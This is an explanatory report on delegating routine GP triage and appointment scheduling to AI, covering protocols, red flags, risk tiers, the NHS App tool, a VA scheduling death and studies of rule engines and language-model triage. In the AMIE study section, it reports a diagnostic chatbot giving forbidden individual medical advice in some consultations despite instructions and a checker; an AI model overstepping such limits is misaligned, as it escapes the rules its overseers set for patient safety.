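# Delegating low-risk triage and appointment scheduling to AI: protocols, red flags, escalation, audit trails and later review

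## What is delegated, and on what conditions

General practices receive large numbers of requests for care, many of them routine, such as a check-up a doctor has already asked for, a sore throat, or a question a pharmacist could answer. Health services have begun to use AI systems to sort these requests and book the resulting appointments. In most places, a clinician still reviews each decision before the patient hears of it. In a harder and so far rarer arrangement, the system acts first, within written limits, and clinicians check its work afterwards.

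Just over 43 per cent of people in England contacted their GP practice online in three weeks of autumn 2025, while 41 per cent phoned, according to official figures in Health Tech World's *More people in England now contacting GPs online, study finds* (2025). NHS England Digital (2025) counted 5.1 million online submissions to practices in August 2025, of which 3.5 million were clinical.

A hypothetical practice receives 10,000 online requests a month. At the August 2025 rate of 88.9 requests per 1,000 registered patients, it would have about 112,000 patients, so it is a large group with several sites. An AI system books routine follow-ups and sorts three minor complaints, and staff handle everything else. At 7.40 on a Monday evening, a 58-year-old man asks online for an appointment. His doctor started him on a new blood-pressure tablet four weeks ago and told him to come back for a check.

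| What the system does | Who used to decide |
|---|---|
| It matches the message to the protocol for blood-pressure reviews. | A receptionist reading the inbox decided what the request was about. |
| It asks about chest pain, fainting, sudden severe headache and weakness on one side. He answers no to each. | A receptionist or nurse decided whether to ring him, and what to ask. |
| It finds the doctor's instruction in his record and confirms that the review is due. | A receptionist decided whether the record supported the request, or asked the doctor. |
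| It settles on a routine appointment with a nurse within two weeks. | A clinician, or a receptionist with a list, decided how soon and with whom. |
| It offers several times, and he takes Thursday at 9.10. | A receptionist decided which slots to offer. |
| It tells him what to do if he feels worse before Thursday, and closes the request. | Whoever took the call decided what warning to give and that nothing more was needed. |

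According to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026), such a request typically went to the practice's inbox on the older route, and a reception team or doctor triaged it within a target time of 24 hours. Here, nobody at the practice makes a decision on Monday evening. Clinicians had already written down which symptoms rule a patient out, how soon a review should happen and which staff may do it. The practice has delegated applying those rules, including the judgement that a particular patient fits them.

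### Terms and measures

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and which service should provide it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at first contact as often less about diagnosis than about working out what a patient is asking for and where to send the request. The outcome, called the disposition, is self-care, pharmacy, a routine appointment, a same-day appointment or the emergency department. A protocol is a written, clinically approved set of questions, rules and permitted dispositions for a defined group of patients, in this case adults whose doctor has asked for a blood-pressure review. A red flag is a symptom, sign or fact that may indicate serious illness and removes the case from routine handling. If the man had reported chest pain, the system would no longer have been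 allowed to book him a routine appointment, and his case would have gone to a person.

Under-triage gives a patient a less urgent disposition than the case requires, and over-triage a more urgent one. Under-triage can injure that patient, while over-triage mostly affects other people, who wait longer when someone with a cold takes a same-day slot. Designers therefore tend towards caution. NHS 111, the English telephone and online service for urgent problems, follows fixed algorithms, and Shaw and colleagues note that such systems may over-triage on purpose when information is limited. This kind of protocol triage predates the current AI tools and operates on a very large scale. *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026), from NHS England Digital, records almost 27 million triaged calls to the 111 and 999 lines in the twelve months to July 2026.

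Measuring how well a system triages is easier if the task is reduced to one yes-or-no question: does this request need care today? A request that needs care today is a true positive if the system flags it and a false negative if it doesn't. A request that can wait is a false positive if the system flags it and a true negative if it doesn't.

- Sensitivity is the share of urgent requests that the system flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
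- Specificity is the share of non-urgent requests that the system leaves alone: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged requests that really are urgent: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests need care today, and the system flags 18 of them along with 49 of the other 980. Its sensitivity is 18/20, or 90 per cent, and its specificity is 931/980, or 95 per cent. Its positive predictive value is only 18/67, or about 27 per cent, because urgent requests are so rare that a 5 per cent error rate among the rest produces more false alarms than correct flags. If 200 of the 1,000 requests were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 82 per cent.

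The system treated 933 requests as routine, meaning it would handle them alone, and it was right about 931 of them, or 99.8 per cent. But even a system that never flagged anything would be right 98 per cent of the time. A high overall accuracy figure is therefore close to worthless for low-risk work, and the practice needs to know the sensitivity. Sensitivity is also the hardest of these figures to estimate, because measuring it requires a good number of urgent cases, and low-risk work by definition supplies few.

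### Three arrangements

"AI triage" can refer to three arrangements that differ in who decides and when. In the first, the AI only advises. It summarises the message and may suggest an urgency, and a clinician chooses the disposition. In the second, called prior review, the AI decides, but a clinician must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the third, called retrospective review, the AI's decisions take effect before a clinician checks all or a sample of them.

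If no clinician logs in until Wednesday, the man with the new tablet has to wait until then when the AI only advises or needs approval. Under retrospective review, the AI books his appointment on Monday evening, but if it misreads his message, the mistake also stands from Monday evening until someone reviews it. Only retrospective review delegates the decision fully. Advice and prior review are safer because a clinician handles every request, but they take much more clinician time. At one minute each, approving 10,000 requests a month takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time post. In practice, an AI that is meant only to advise can also end up making most of the decisions, if the clinician accepts nearly every suggestion without reading the message.

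Conditional delegation lets the system act without prior approval within stated limits. The permission lapses when a stated condition fails, for example when the supplier replaces the version that the practice tested. A service can also move in stages from reviewing the system's decisions before they take effect to reviewing them afterwards, as Utah's phased pilots do.

Something close to full delegation is already in use in England. Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, became available to more than one million patients through the NHS App in April 2026. Patients describe their symptoms, receive an instant disposition and, if they need an appointment, choose from an average of 61 slots. In the process Health Tech World described, no clinician intervenes between the disposition and the booking. At practices already using the product outside the app, average waits fell from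 11 days to 3, and peak-hour calls fell by 47 per cent. Some of these figures come from an independent evaluation by Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional innovation body whose chief executive also praised the product in the same article. The figures measure access and do not show how often the instant disposition was correct.

Shaw and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that final decisions remain subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS. Smart Triage is hard to reconcile with the first claim, unless practices check the bookings before patients arrive.

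### Where the idea comes from

Nursing had rules for delegation long before anyone proposed delegating to software. In the 1990s the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, an association of American nursing regulators, set out five "rights" that a nurse should check before handing over a task: the right task, in the right circumstance, to the right person, with the right direction and under the right supervision. For example, a nurse can ask an assistant to measure blood pressure when the patient is stable, but the circumstance is wrong if the patient has just fainted. The assistant must be trained for the task. The nurse must explain what to measure and which reading should prompt a call, then stay available and look at the results. The nurse remains accountable for the patient throughout.

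Each right has a counterpart in the invented practice. The protocol defines the task and the circumstance, and its written rules serve as the direction. The right person is a specific version of the system that the practice has tested. Supervision consists of escalation to staff, a usable record and later review.

Under American nursing guidance, however, a nurse may not delegate clinical judgement, and triage involves judgement. One way round this is a standing order, a written instruction from a doctor that lets a nurse carry out a specified act for any patient who meets stated criteria, such as giving a flu vaccine to every adult without a listed contraindication. The doctor exercises judgement once for a whole class of patients, and the nurse checks that each patient belongs to it. A triage protocol is meant to let an AI system work in the same way.

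The comparison no longer holds when the nurse does more than check criteria. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill will stop, even if no criterion on the sheet calls for it. Nobody should assume an AI system will do this unless it has been built and tested to do so. A nurse can also refuse a task, and can lose a licence over a bad decision.

The second source is computer science. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people decide in advance which kinds of cases a model can be trusted with, and that the model act only on those. Asking a person to weigh the AI's advice on every case suits high-stakes decisions such as bail, but it is too slow for large numbers of minor ones, such as which comments a website should hide.

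To test this, they trained a model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments to recognise abuse, and recruited 240 crowdworkers. Most of the workers searched a collection of comments for a word, saw how the model had labelled the comments containing it and, if satisfied, added a rule to trust the model whenever it called a comment with that word abusive. A quarter of the workers had no model and wrote the kind of keyword rules that moderators already use, which report every comment containing a given word. Half of all the workers were given other Wikipedia comments, and the other half were given Reddit comments. The model did clearly worse on the Reddit comments, which were unlike its training data.

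Lai and colleagues judged the rules mainly by precision (positive predictive value). On both collections, the model was more precise with the workers' rules than without them. The model and rules together also beat the plain keyword rules on the Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, workers who had seen a list of the words the model most relied on wrote rules that, as a set, did worse than those of workers who had no model. The workers seem not to have noticed the difference, since their confidence in the model and in their own rules did not differ significantly between the two collections.

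That result should worry a practice that buys a system developed on other people's patients, because it is in the same position as the Reddit group. Sensible staff can choose which cases to trust a weak model with, feel sure of their choice, and gain less than they think. The study's measure of success also suits a practice poorly. Lai and colleagues gave sensitivity (which they call recall) a low priority because volunteer moderators can leave a missed comment where it is, but a practice cannot do that with a missed heart attack. Someone also has to receive the cases that fall outside the trusted region. The researchers left to later research how to monitor the rules in use and how to revise them when the model changes, but a clinical service would have to settle both before it started.

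### The NHS App tool

The largest current plan is in England. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published on 3 July 2026, announced an AI triage tool inside the NHS App. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the first 200,000 are in London. Patients answer questions about their symptoms, which adapt to their answers, and the tool points them towards a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. They can still contact their practice in the traditional ways.

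In the pilot, triage is only partly delegated to the tool. HTN described a process in which the tool writes a summary and a clinician reviews it before the patient gets a call or text with the next steps. The news site UKNIP likewise reported that clinicians will review all the AI's advice during the trial and can override it. The arrangement at national scale is less clear. NHS England says the tool "either directs [patients] to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians information with which to prioritise, and the first option could mean that patients are directed before any clinician sees the request.

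The case for the rollout relies heavily on one result, a 29 per cent fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, which serves 23,000 patients across four sites. LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app* quoted James Murray, health secretary at the time of the announcement, making a slightly different claim, that the pilot cut calls in the 8am rush by about a third. He argued that patients who are happy to use the app free the phone lines for those who are not. That is plausible, but Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had merely moved from phone to screen, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

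A preprint on the pilot compared the AI's decisions with those of GPs but did not analyse phone queues, according to *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026) in Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that scrutinises medical claims. The 29 per cent figure came from an unpublished internal evaluation. The newsletter's *Statistics, claims and AI* (2026) quotes NHS England's explanation that the evaluators compared monthly averages from the practice's phone system for December 2024 to April 2025 with those for December 2025 to April 2026. It also reports that the regulator upheld its writers' complaint about the claim, and that on 30 August they asked for the full evaluation.

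Comparing the same months in both years accounts for winter illness but little else, because there was only one practice and no comparison group. Between the two periods, in October 2025, the government began requiring every practice in England to offer online requests, which may have moved some callers off the phone with or without AI. Even if AI did shorten the queue, that would not show that patients got the right disposition.

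Patient and professional groups have raised different objections. UKNIP reported that Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, which campaigns for older people, had warned that people in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms. This matters for any protocol, because its rules can only work on what the patient enters. The Royal College of Nursing saw potential benefits but wanted qualified professionals to keep the final decision, a condition that, read literally, rules out full delegation. The physiotherapists' professional body, CSP (2026), was concerned that some of its members and their employers may lack the skills, confidence and systems to adopt such tools. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse Today, 49 per cent of respondents were willing to use the tool.

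At the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, Shaw and colleagues are leading an independent evaluation of AI triage in the NHS, including plans for the app. They expect to finish by the end of January 2027, more than a year before the tool is due to reach every user.

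## Choosing the tasks and writing the protocol

Suppose the invented practice receives 10,000 requests a month and delegates two kinds to AI: about 1,400 for a follow-up that a clinician has already ordered, and about 600 concerning a sore throat, hay fever or an insect bite. Staff handle the other 8,000. The partners would probably defend this choice by calling the 2,000 delegated requests low-risk. They need to define that term before they rely on it, because a request that looks trivial can still go badly wrong.

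### What makes a task low-risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, judge the consequence of a wrong decision by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could catch the error before it did harm. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, also ask whether the harm is reversible, how quickly it occurs, and how far the task depends on a physician's reading of the context. A practice can use five tests to choose what to delegate.

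- How bad is the worst plausible error? The typical error is a poor guide, because most misdirected requests cost the patient a few days and nothing else.
- How long does the error take to do harm?
- Can staff put it right afterwards?
- Would anyone notice? A patient booked with the wrong nurse will complain. A patient whom nobody calls back may not know that a call was due.
- How much judgement does the task need? If two competent clinicians apply the written rule to the same patient and disagree, the rule has not captured the decision.

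This list leaves out likelihood because the practice cannot know how often a system makes a given error until it has tested the system, and because even rare errors add up. At 1,400 bookings a month, an error in one of every 1,000 would affect about 17 patients a year.

Retrospective review works only if a reviewer finds the error before it does harm. If staff review a sample of decisions every Friday, they can still move up a blood-pressure check that the system booked a month late, but they will be too late to prevent harm to a patient whose stroke it mistook for a migraine on Monday.

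### The automation scope of practice

A nurse's or pharmacist's scope of practice is the set of acts that their licence permits. Pan and colleagues propose an "automation scope of practice" for AI, in which a hospital or practice splits its work into small tasks and assigns each one to a tier.

- Tier 0 is non-delegable. A physician decides, and the AI may only supply information or options. Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing and withholding urgent care belong here.
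- Tier 1 is assistive. The AI drafts or summarises, for example a clinical note, and a clinician can readily check the result before using it.
- Tier 2 is supervised analysis. The AI may list possible diagnoses or warn of a drug interaction, and a clinician must explicitly accept, change or reject what it offers.
- Tier 3 is conditional delegation. The AI may start a predefined step by itself, within the institution's rules, with an audit trail, later monitoring and set criteria for escalation. The examples are follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and low-risk triage under a protocol.

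The numbers do not rank the tasks by danger. Tier 0 is the strictest, while tier 3 gives the AI the most freedom.

A task can also change tier from one patient to the next. Pan and colleagues would tighten control when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, the case falls outside the conditions the system was validated for, the patient belongs to a vulnerable or underserved group, or an error would be hard to reverse. The request from the 58-year-old man with the new blood-pressure tablet belongs in tier 3 only because his record contains his doctor's instruction to come back. Without that instruction, the system would have to decide whether he needs a review, so his request should go to staff.

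They also want institutions to list in advance the situations where a system may serve some groups worse than others, since a clinician who sees one case at a time can hardly detect a pattern of bias. For instance, the practice might send every message written through an interpreter to staff until its own results show that the system handles these messages as well as others.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed tiers as a whole. Pan and colleagues built them from existing literature, without collecting data or running a formal expert consensus, and they offer the tier assignments as examples to adapt. They write that AI outputs cannot by themselves commit a patient to action, yet they let tier 3 automation initiate steps in a patient's care. These statements are compatible for follow-ups, because a doctor has already decided on the review and the system only finds a time. They are harder to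 reconcile for a sore throat, where the system sends the patient to a pharmacy before any clinician has made a decision about them. Pan and colleagues' own example of delegated triage is more modest, with AI helping to prioritise stable outpatient referrals. A practice that lets AI sort minor complaints alone is going further than they clearly endorse, and it needs stronger evidence for that than for the bookings.

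### Six tasks compared

The five tests give quite different profiles for tasks that might all arrive through the same online form.

| Task | Worst plausible error | Time before harm | Can staff put it right? | Who would notice? | Judgement needed | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a routine appointment | The patient loses the old slot and gets no new one | Weeks or months | Usually | Perhaps nobody | Very little | AI, within the protocol |
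| Booking a follow-up that a doctor ordered | The review happens too late | Usually weeks, sometimes days | Usually | Perhaps nobody | Little, if the doctor gave a date | AI, within the protocol |
| Contacting a patient who missed an appointment | The patient drops out of care | Days to months | Not always | Probably nobody | Some, since a few patients need a call today | AI sends reminders, and a named member of staff owns the list |
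| Sorting a sore throat | A patient with a dangerous infection goes to a pharmacy | Hours or days | Usually, if the patient comes back | The patient or the pharmacist | Moderate | AI, within a narrow protocol |
| Responding to dizziness after a new tablet | The patient falls or has a serious reaction | Hours or days | Not always | The patient, who may put up with it | A good deal | Clinician, after the AI has asked questions |
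| Deciding whether chest pain can wait | A heart attack goes untreated | Minutes or hours | Often not | The patient, perhaps too late | A great deal | Clinician |

Chest pain fails every test. The three administrative tasks do well on judgement and mostly on speed, so people think of them as safe, but they do badly on detection. A sore throat has a worse possible outcome than a moved appointment, but the patient feels ill and so has a reason to come back. A patient whose review appointment disappears from the calendar without notice may feel well for months and have no reason to get in touch.

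### Can scheduling harm anyone?

Kandikatla and Radeljić use automated appointment scheduling as their healthcare example of a task that needs only light oversight. They say errors may cause delays, missed appointments or minor dissatisfaction but are "unlikely to cause direct harm". They rate the influence of the system's output on the decision as medium and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, which together give a low-to-medium risk. At that level, the system may run by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong.

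A death in Columbus, Ohio, is hard to reconcile with the second rating. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, and its independent watchdog investigated the death in VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024). The software was an ordinary electronic health record with a scheduling function and no AI.

The patient had a history of depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use, and returned to VA care in spring 2022 after a gap of more than ten months. The patient saw a psychologist on day 3, counting from the first call, and missed a return appointment on day 14. The psychologist left a voicemail. An assistant left another, posted a letter and marked the appointment as a no-show. VA rules required three phone calls on separate days as well as a letter, and the no-show status should have put the patient in a queue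 that prompted schedulers to keep trying. A fault in the new software kept the missed appointment out of the queue, and staff did not complete the calls.

On day 45, about a month after the patient also missed a primary care appointment, an assistant phoned and wrote again. The patient died on day 56 of an accidental inhalant overdose. Staff reported the fault on day 64, and the supplier, Oracle Health, recorded it as fixed on day 135. A funeral home told the hospital of the death the next day.

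The inspectors concluded that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's disengagement from treatment, and to the relapse and death. They also found that a nurse practitioner had not taken a full mental health history, that the psychologist had not properly evaluated severe depression, and that staff had not sent the regular supportive letters due after VA removed a suicide-risk flag from the record. The patient had been hard to reach in earlier years too, so two more phone calls might have changed nothing. Still, the case shows how a scheduling fault could plausibly lead to serious harm, and staff did not report the fault until 50 days after the missed appointment.

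This software had another routing fault, which VA OIG treated as separate. Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reported that the system sent more than 11,000 clinical orders to an "unknown queue" at a VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, directly harming at least 149 veterans.

Kandikatla and Radeljić's own method gives a different result if the ratings change. A system that books appointments unaided arguably has high influence, since no other evidence or opinion enters the decision. If the consequence is medium, the risk becomes medium-high, and they would want a person to approve each output before it takes effect. But this approval would not have helped in Columbus, where nobody had made a wrong booking. The failure came afterwards, when a missed appointment led to no further action. Comparing missed appointments with the rebooking queue every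 day would have been much more likely to catch it. VA OIG recommended continuous monitoring of the scheduling functions and closed the recommendation as implemented in April 2025.

According to the report, from May 2022 VA required fewer contact attempts after missed mental health appointments at sites with the new software than at sites with the old one. The official responsible told inspectors that the new software did not readily track attempts for a specific appointment, and that VA had reduced the requirement to "make this workable". In effect, the software's limits had set the standard of care. A practice can avoid this by choosing software only after clinicians have written down what must happen to a patient.

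### When a booking becomes triage

Scheduling can also become a clinical decision when the software works as designed. LSU Law's *Triage*, an American legal text, describes this happening at a front desk. If the appointments clerk may turn away patients who owe money, or has no way to fit anyone in sooner than the calendar allows, the clerk is deciding who needs care, even though the doctor never intended that. In the text's example, an obstetrician tells a pregnant patient to return in three days for a stitch in her cervix, which may open too early. If the clerk books her in three weeks, she could lose the pregnancy.

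Booking software can repeat that mistake for every patient. Suppose the nurse's clinic is full and the first free slot for the man with the new tablet is five weeks away. Offering him that slot in effect decides that he can wait five weeks, although his doctor never said so. Closing his request because no slot is free would go further, in effect deciding that he does not need the review. LSU Law recommends consulting a physician before denying anyone a timely appointment. For software, that means giving every follow-up a latest safe date and sending the request to a person when no slot is free before then.

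### What the protocol must fix

A protocol for delegated work must cover questions that an experienced receptionist would settle by asking a colleague. The fictional practice writes one sheet for each kind of request, and two are shown below. The clinical details are only examples, and a real practice's clinicians would set their own from current guidelines.

| What the sheet fixes | Blood-pressure follow-up | Sore throat |
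|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Adults whose doctor has recorded an instruction to return for a blood-pressure check | Adults who have had a sore throat for less than a week |
| Who is excluded | Pregnant patients, and anyone whose message mentions another symptom or problem | Pregnant patients, anyone with a weakened immune system, and anyone who has already contacted the practice about this illness |
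| Required questions | Chest pain, fainting, sudden severe headache, weakness on one side | Trouble breathing, inability to swallow fluids, duration, current medicines |
| Permitted dispositions | Routine appointment with a nurse | Self-care or pharmacy |
| Latest safe date | Six weeks after the patient started the tablet, or earlier if the doctor gave an earlier date | The patient contacts the practice again after a week if no better, and at once if worse |
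| Changes and missed appointments | The system books the new slot before it releases the old one. A missed appointment goes on reception's list the same day | Not applicable, since the system books no appointment |
| When the system must stop | A red flag, an answer that stays unclear after one repeat, a request to speak to a person, or no slot before the latest safe date | A red flag, an answer that stays unclear after one repeat, or a request to speak to a person |
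| Version and clinical owner | Version 1.0, owned by the GP who leads on heart disease | Version 1.0, owned by the GP who leads on urgent care |

Hay fever and insect bites each have a sheet in the same form. The man's request meets every condition on the first sheet. He started his tablet four weeks ago, so the latest safe date is two weeks away, and Thursday at 9.10 is well before that.

The system may choose only from a fixed list of dispositions. If none is right for a patient, it must refer the patient to a member of staff rather than pick the closest match. For example, if the list does not include same-day appointments, a patient with a sore throat who may need one goes to staff. Separate rules cover the handover.

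The practice counts the latest safe date from the start of treatment because a limit of "within two weeks" can move later each time a patient reschedules. If the man moved his appointment twice, each time on the day it was due, and the system restarted the two weeks with each request, his review could fall more than eight weeks after he started the tablet. Under the six-week limit, his request would go to a person as soon as no slot was left before that date.

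Under the rule on changes, the system may cancel an appointment only if it books a replacement. A patient who wants to cancel altogether goes on a list for staff. If the nurse is off sick and the system cannot rebook her patients in time, they go on the list too. Patients can miss even a prompt replacement. In late 2020 the Columbus clinic cancelled the same patient's psychiatry appointment and rebooked it for the following day, and the patient did not attend. The practice therefore treats a request as complete only when the appointment has taken place or staff have closed the request and given a reason.

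The sheet's named owner and version number show who may change it and which rules applied to a given patient. If the heart-disease lead shortens the limit to five weeks, she issues version 1.1, and the system may not act alone again until the practice has tested it with that version. Pan and colleagues would go further and have a committee of clinicians, informatics staff, safety staff and legal advisers approve each use. A large hospital can probably manage that, but in a group of GP surgeries the job may fall to two partners and a practice manager.

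### Binding the software to the protocol

A written protocol protects patients only if the software follows it. The traditional way to ensure this is a rule engine, a program that presents fixed questions and applies if-then rules to the answers, so the same answers always produce the same disposition. The blood-pressure sheet has four yes-or-no safety questions, which allow only 16 combinations of answers, so staff can test all of them before the system goes live.

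A rule engine can use only the information its questions collect. If a patient adds that his ankles have swollen since he started taking a tablet, the engine cannot use this unless someone wrote a question about it. It also depends on how patients answer. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, 2,274 stable adults who had walked into an emergency department used a phone app based on the Manchester Triage System, a standard set of rules for ranking urgency. The app put 83.6 per cent of them in an urgent category, while professionals using the same system put 54.4 per cent there. For the "very urgent" category, the figures were 43.3 and 13.6 per cent. Clinicians can see the patient and discount an alarming answer, but an app has to accept the answer as given. A practice with that much over-triage would save its staff little work, and the totals do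 not rule out dangerous under-triage of some patients.

The problem is worse when a system has to handle a wide range of complaints. The review *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* cites a test of 23 symptom checkers, some rule-based and others statistical, that had to deal with almost any complaint. They gave appropriate triage advice in only 57 per cent of standardised cases. With only four sheets, the practice's system has a much easier task, although that alone doesn't prove it will do it well.

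### A language model that follows flowcharts

A second approach keeps the fixed rules but lets patients write in their own words. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) converted 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family medical guide into a form that software can follow. A patient gives their age, sex and main concern. The system finds the ten charts whose descriptions best match these details, and a language model chooses one. If none fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention directly.

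The system then asks the patient the chart's questions one at a time. A language model classifies each reply by whether it is on topic, answers the question, means yes or no, and sounds unsure. The system moves to the next box only after a clear yes or no, and otherwise asks again. The chart determines the route and the final advice, and a clinician can later read the exact path the patient took.

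Liu and colleagues' design keeps the flowcharts outside the language model, in a database that people can read and edit, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* described the chatbot as trained on them. Keeping the charts separate is an advantage for a practice because its clinicians can change a rule without retraining the model.

Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately, using text that four language models wrote in the role of patients. For the choice of chart, each model wrote 2,000 opening statements, 20 per chart. The system picked the right chart 84.66 per cent of the time, compared with 78.40 per cent for a language model alone. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the statements, from 90.60 per cent for GPT-4o to 79.60 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

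In the second stage, each model wrote 40 replies to each of the 930 questions in the charts, or 37,200 replies. The system handled 99.10 per cent of them acceptably. Asking again counted as acceptable even if the system had misread the reply, as long as it had marked the reply as uncertain. A confident misreading that sent the patient down the wrong branch, for example, was unacceptable.

Patients need both stages to work. The chance of choosing the right chart and then handling one reply properly is 0.8466 × 0.991, or 83.9 per cent. But the 37,200 items were single replies, not whole conversations, and most charts ask more than one question. If errors are independent and equally likely on each question, the chance of choosing the right chart and making no mistake over *n* questions is 0.8466 × 0.991ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for five questions and 77 per cent for ten.

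These numbers do not measure how often patients would get the right advice. A wheezing patient may end up on the chart for difficulty breathing and still receive a suitable disposition. In a more worrying simulated case, a 12-year-old girl described a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, and the system chose the anxiety chart instead of the chest pain chart. The system could not detect or recover from such an error. Liu and colleagues did not test it on real patients.

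They suggest showing patients the three closest charts, because the right one was among them 95.29 per cent of the time. This would have left part of the triage to the girl, who might have spotted "chest pain" on the list or agreed that she was anxious.

Having only four sheets would make the choice simpler for the invented practice. However, the study did not test how reliably the system recognises a request that matches no chart, because every test statement was written to match one of the 100 charts. At the practice, 8,000 of 10,000 requests match none of the sheets. If the system wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of those, it would put 80 patients a month through a protocol that does not apply to them. For follow-ups, though not for sore throats, the system can reduce this risk by starting from the doctor's instruction in the record, so that the patient's wording cannot select the blood-pressure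 sheet when no doctor has ordered a review.

### A language model given the protocol as instructions

The cheapest option is to give a general language model the protocol as written instructions and let it run the conversation. It can handle messages that mention swollen ankles, contain spelling mistakes or raise three problems at once. But no separate program makes it follow the protocol, so it may skip a required question or offer a disposition the protocol doesn't list. Because its wording varies, staff cannot check every path in advance.

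Two studies tested general chatbots on triage without a local protocol. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variations each. The tool under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial, found that members of the public judged where to seek care no better after consulting an older version of ChatGPT (54.8 per cent correct before, 54.2 per cent after). Those who used Ada, a dedicated symptom-assessment app, improved from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. Neither study tested a model instructed to follow a narrow protocol. Such a model might do considerably better, but the practice would have to show that it does.

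The trial is also relevant to any system that gives advice instead of making a booking. When people had judged a case wrongly and Ada advised them correctly, they changed their minds only 37 per cent of the time. The practice's system could correctly advise a patient with a sore throat to see a pharmacist, and the patient might still go to the emergency department.

A rule engine and a language model can also work together. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* favours hybrids that add statistical methods to a base of agreed medical rules, though its case for them is a hypothesis. In the invented practice, the rule engine would ask the required questions and choose the disposition, while a language model would check the free text for anything the questions had missed. The model could remove patients from the routine route but never add them, so if it misread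 a harmless remark, a receptionist would have one more message to answer.

### Letting the AI take the history while a physician decides

Assessing dizziness after a new tablet takes too much judgement to delegate, but asking the patient about it still takes up a clinician's time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google researchers built for such cases. They adapted AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, to interview patients but barred it from giving them individual medical advice. The paper's definition of advice covers any diagnosis and any recommendation about treatment, tests or referral that is tailored to the patient. Sending someone with a sore throat to a pharmacy would probably break that rule, but the system could book a review that a doctor has already ordered.

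The system takes a history, asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and then summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A separate AI component checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it, and can try up to three times to rewrite a reply that contains any. Vedadi and colleagues added this component because they considered instructions alone "an insufficient safeguard". Patients often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician can read the transcript, edit the drafts, and either release the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

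Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 text-based scenarios. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restriction. More experienced physicians supervised without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

The AI gave no individual advice in 90.0 per cent of its consultations, compared with 91.7 per cent for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7 per cent for early-career physicians. Even with a dedicated checker, it gave such advice in six of the 60 conversations. It covered 64.2 per cent of the red-flag symptoms that examiners had listed, more than either group of clinicians, but still left out over a third. Supervisors accepted its message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios.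 They needed about 40 per cent less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study.

The comparison, which involved no real patients, probably favors the AI because physicians do not normally interview patients while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study likely underestimates what clinicians can do.

The supervisors' results matter at least as much to a practice that sees a physician's approval as the safe alternative to delegation. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7 per cent of the AI's cases and made it worse in 21.7 per cent. The independent raters judged the supervisors' final decision favourably in half of the cases. A practice that uses this arrangement for dizziness will need to check the physicians' decisions as well as the AI's questions.

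## Testing the system before it acts on its own

The invented practice now has a written protocol and software that is supposed to follow it. It can test the software on written cases, then on simulated patients, then on past requests. Next, it can run the system silently, so that the system decides live requests but nobody acts on its decisions. Finally, it can use the system live with a clinician approving each decision. The first three tests put no patient at risk, so the practice should find as many faults as it can during them, but it will learn the least from them about how real patients behave.

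### What to compare the system with

The system should be judged against the care patients get now, which also has errors. A receptionist can miss a worrying line in a long message, and a nurse can choose too late a slot. If staff give 2 per cent of patients too late an appointment and the system does this to 1 per cent, rejecting the system because it makes mistakes would leave patients worse off. But if the staff figure is 0.2 per cent, adopting the same system would make care worse.

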